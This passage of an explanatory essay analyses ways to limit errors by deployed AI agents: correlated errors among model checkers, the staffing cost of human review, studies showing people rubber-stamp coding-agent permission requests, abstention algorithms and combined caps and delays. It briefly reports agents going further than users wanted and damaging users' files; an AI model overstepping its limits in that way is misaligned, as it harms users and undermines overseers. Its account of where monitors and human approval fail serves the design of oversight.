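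Shared errors can make a majority vote much less accurate than it would be if models erred independently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The average model scored about 75%, so with independent errors the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. It was actually right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of the shared failures came from a few unfair questions that referred to documents the models didn't have.

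Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model checked the answers of less accurate models, it also overestimated their accuracy, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

An operator should measure which models make different mistakes before choosing a checker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared four pairs of models on hard science questions, and its measure of shared wrong answers ranged from 0.465 for one pair to 0.021 for another. Different instructions may not be enough. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each voter a different way of reasoning about competition mathematics, and this didn't help.

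A checker can be more independent if it sees different information from the agent it checks. Anthropic's check for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't mislead it.

The voting rule also matters. For a dangerous action, an operator can require every checker to approve. Three independent checkers that are each wrong 1% of the time would all approve only one bad action in a million, but they would delay about 3% of good ones. If a tenth of their errors were shared, they would approve at least one bad action in 1,000. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the rule based on how serious each kind of mistake was cut losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for shared errors increased the reduction to about 16%.

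### The cost of asking people

An agent can also ask a person when it is unsure, as in the designs with a mentor. If it asks about 0.1% of its 10 million daily actions, it asks 10,000 questions a day. At five minutes each, answering them takes 833 hours, or 104 people working eight-hour days without a break. The operator needs about 146 people to cover seven days a week if each works five.

If these helpers make a serious mistake once in 10,000 answers, they add one error a day. That is small compared with the 1,000 errors a day the system would otherwise make, but it is 365 times a limit of one error a year. The actual number could be higher because the agent sends them the hardest cases.

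The errors the agent makes without asking for help are usually a bigger problem than the helpers' errors. If it asks about 90% of the decisions it would have got wrong, 100 errors a day remain, plus the one from the helpers. More helpers would not reduce those 100 unless the agent also asked more or better questions.

Waymo runs a service of this kind for its driverless cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the car can use or reject the advice. With more than 400,000 rides a week, the assistants have less than two minutes per ride on average, so the system works only if most rides need no help.

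A helper can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case from January 2026 in Austin, Texas. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. It did, but the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

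### How carefully people approve requests

Coding agents provide the best evidence on what happens when people have to answer many requests. Claude Code's manual mode asks for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them too.

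Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

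The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The automatic check did worse in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic says the check is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

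But the experiment suggests that inattentive approval adds little to an automatic check. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed.

Other studies of developers have found similar results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests.

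Some requests don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine but not show what is in the script. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

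The helpers in the staffing example would each answer 96 questions a day, well beyond the point where most testers had stopped paying attention. Five minutes per question should allow more care than a quick click, but the operator can't assume that the helpers' error rate will stay at 1 in 10,000. The operator can check this by adding some questions with known answers, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Asking about larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may reject a plan because they want something else.

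### Declining to act

When no helper is available, an agent can decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent whose existing policy works on familiar inputs. For each input, the agent either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining earns zero, while acting earns at most one point but can lose any amount. The agent learns an action's payoff only by taking it.

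As in Plaut's earlier design with a mentor, similar inputs are assumed to lead to similar results. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It measures how far the input is from the familiar kind. If the distance is above a limit, it abstains.
2. It sorts the inputs within the limit into small groups and records the average result of acting in each.
3. It acts unless the record for that group shows, after allowing for chance, that acting does harm.

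The limit on distance grows very slowly with the planned length of the run, from about 13.8 for a million steps to 16.1 for ten million. If the inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per step, compared with always making the better choice, shrinks towards zero.

An agent that abstains on unfamiliar inputs gives up whatever it could have gained by acting on them. It also never learns whether acting would have been safe, because abstaining provides no information. If 2% of 10 million daily inputs were too unfamiliar to act on, 200,000 tasks a day would go undone unless someone else did them. If every input is far from any familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss will shrink towards zero.

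Abstention doesn't prevent every error either. Within the limit, the agent may have to cause harm several times before it can tell from its record that it should stop. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a loss of any size becomes tolerable in their model if the run is long enough, so the model doesn't cover errors that nothing can make up for.

As with the mentor design, learning is very slow when inputs take many numbers to describe. Doing nothing also has to be safe, which it is for an insurance claim that can wait in a queue but not for a car in moving traffic.

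### Choosing a measure

For frequent small errors, an operator can usually start with measures that lower the average harm, such as staged release and a checker that makes different mistakes from the system it checks. These errors are common enough to count, so the operator can find out within days whether a measure works. Asking a person makes sense only when the answer prevents enough harm to justify the person's time, and for most small errors it doesn't.

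Rare irreversible errors may never appear in a test, so the operator needs measures that help even if its estimate of the error rate is wrong. Caps, delays and protected backups limit the damage at any error rate. Abstaining also helps, if doing nothing is safe.

Combining measures can reduce the total much further. In the earlier example, the system took 80,000 irreversible actions a day and made a serious error in one of every 10,000. The table adds one measure at a time:

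| Measure added | Irreversible actions a day | Serious irreversible errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 8 a day |
| Delays that make 90% of these actions reversible | 8,000 | 0.8 a day |
| An automatic check that catches 89% of errors | 8,000 | 32 a year |
| A cap on the remaining irreversible actions | 250 | 1 a year |

These figures hold only if people notice the reversible errors in time and the check works as well on the remaining errors as it did in Anthropic's experiment. If the hardest actions to undo are also the hardest to judge, more errors will get through.

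The cap gives up almost 97% of the irreversible actions that remain after the delays, but it makes careful human review possible. Five people could review 50 actions each and spend more than nine minutes on every one. Reviewing all 80,000 with the same care would take 1,600 people.
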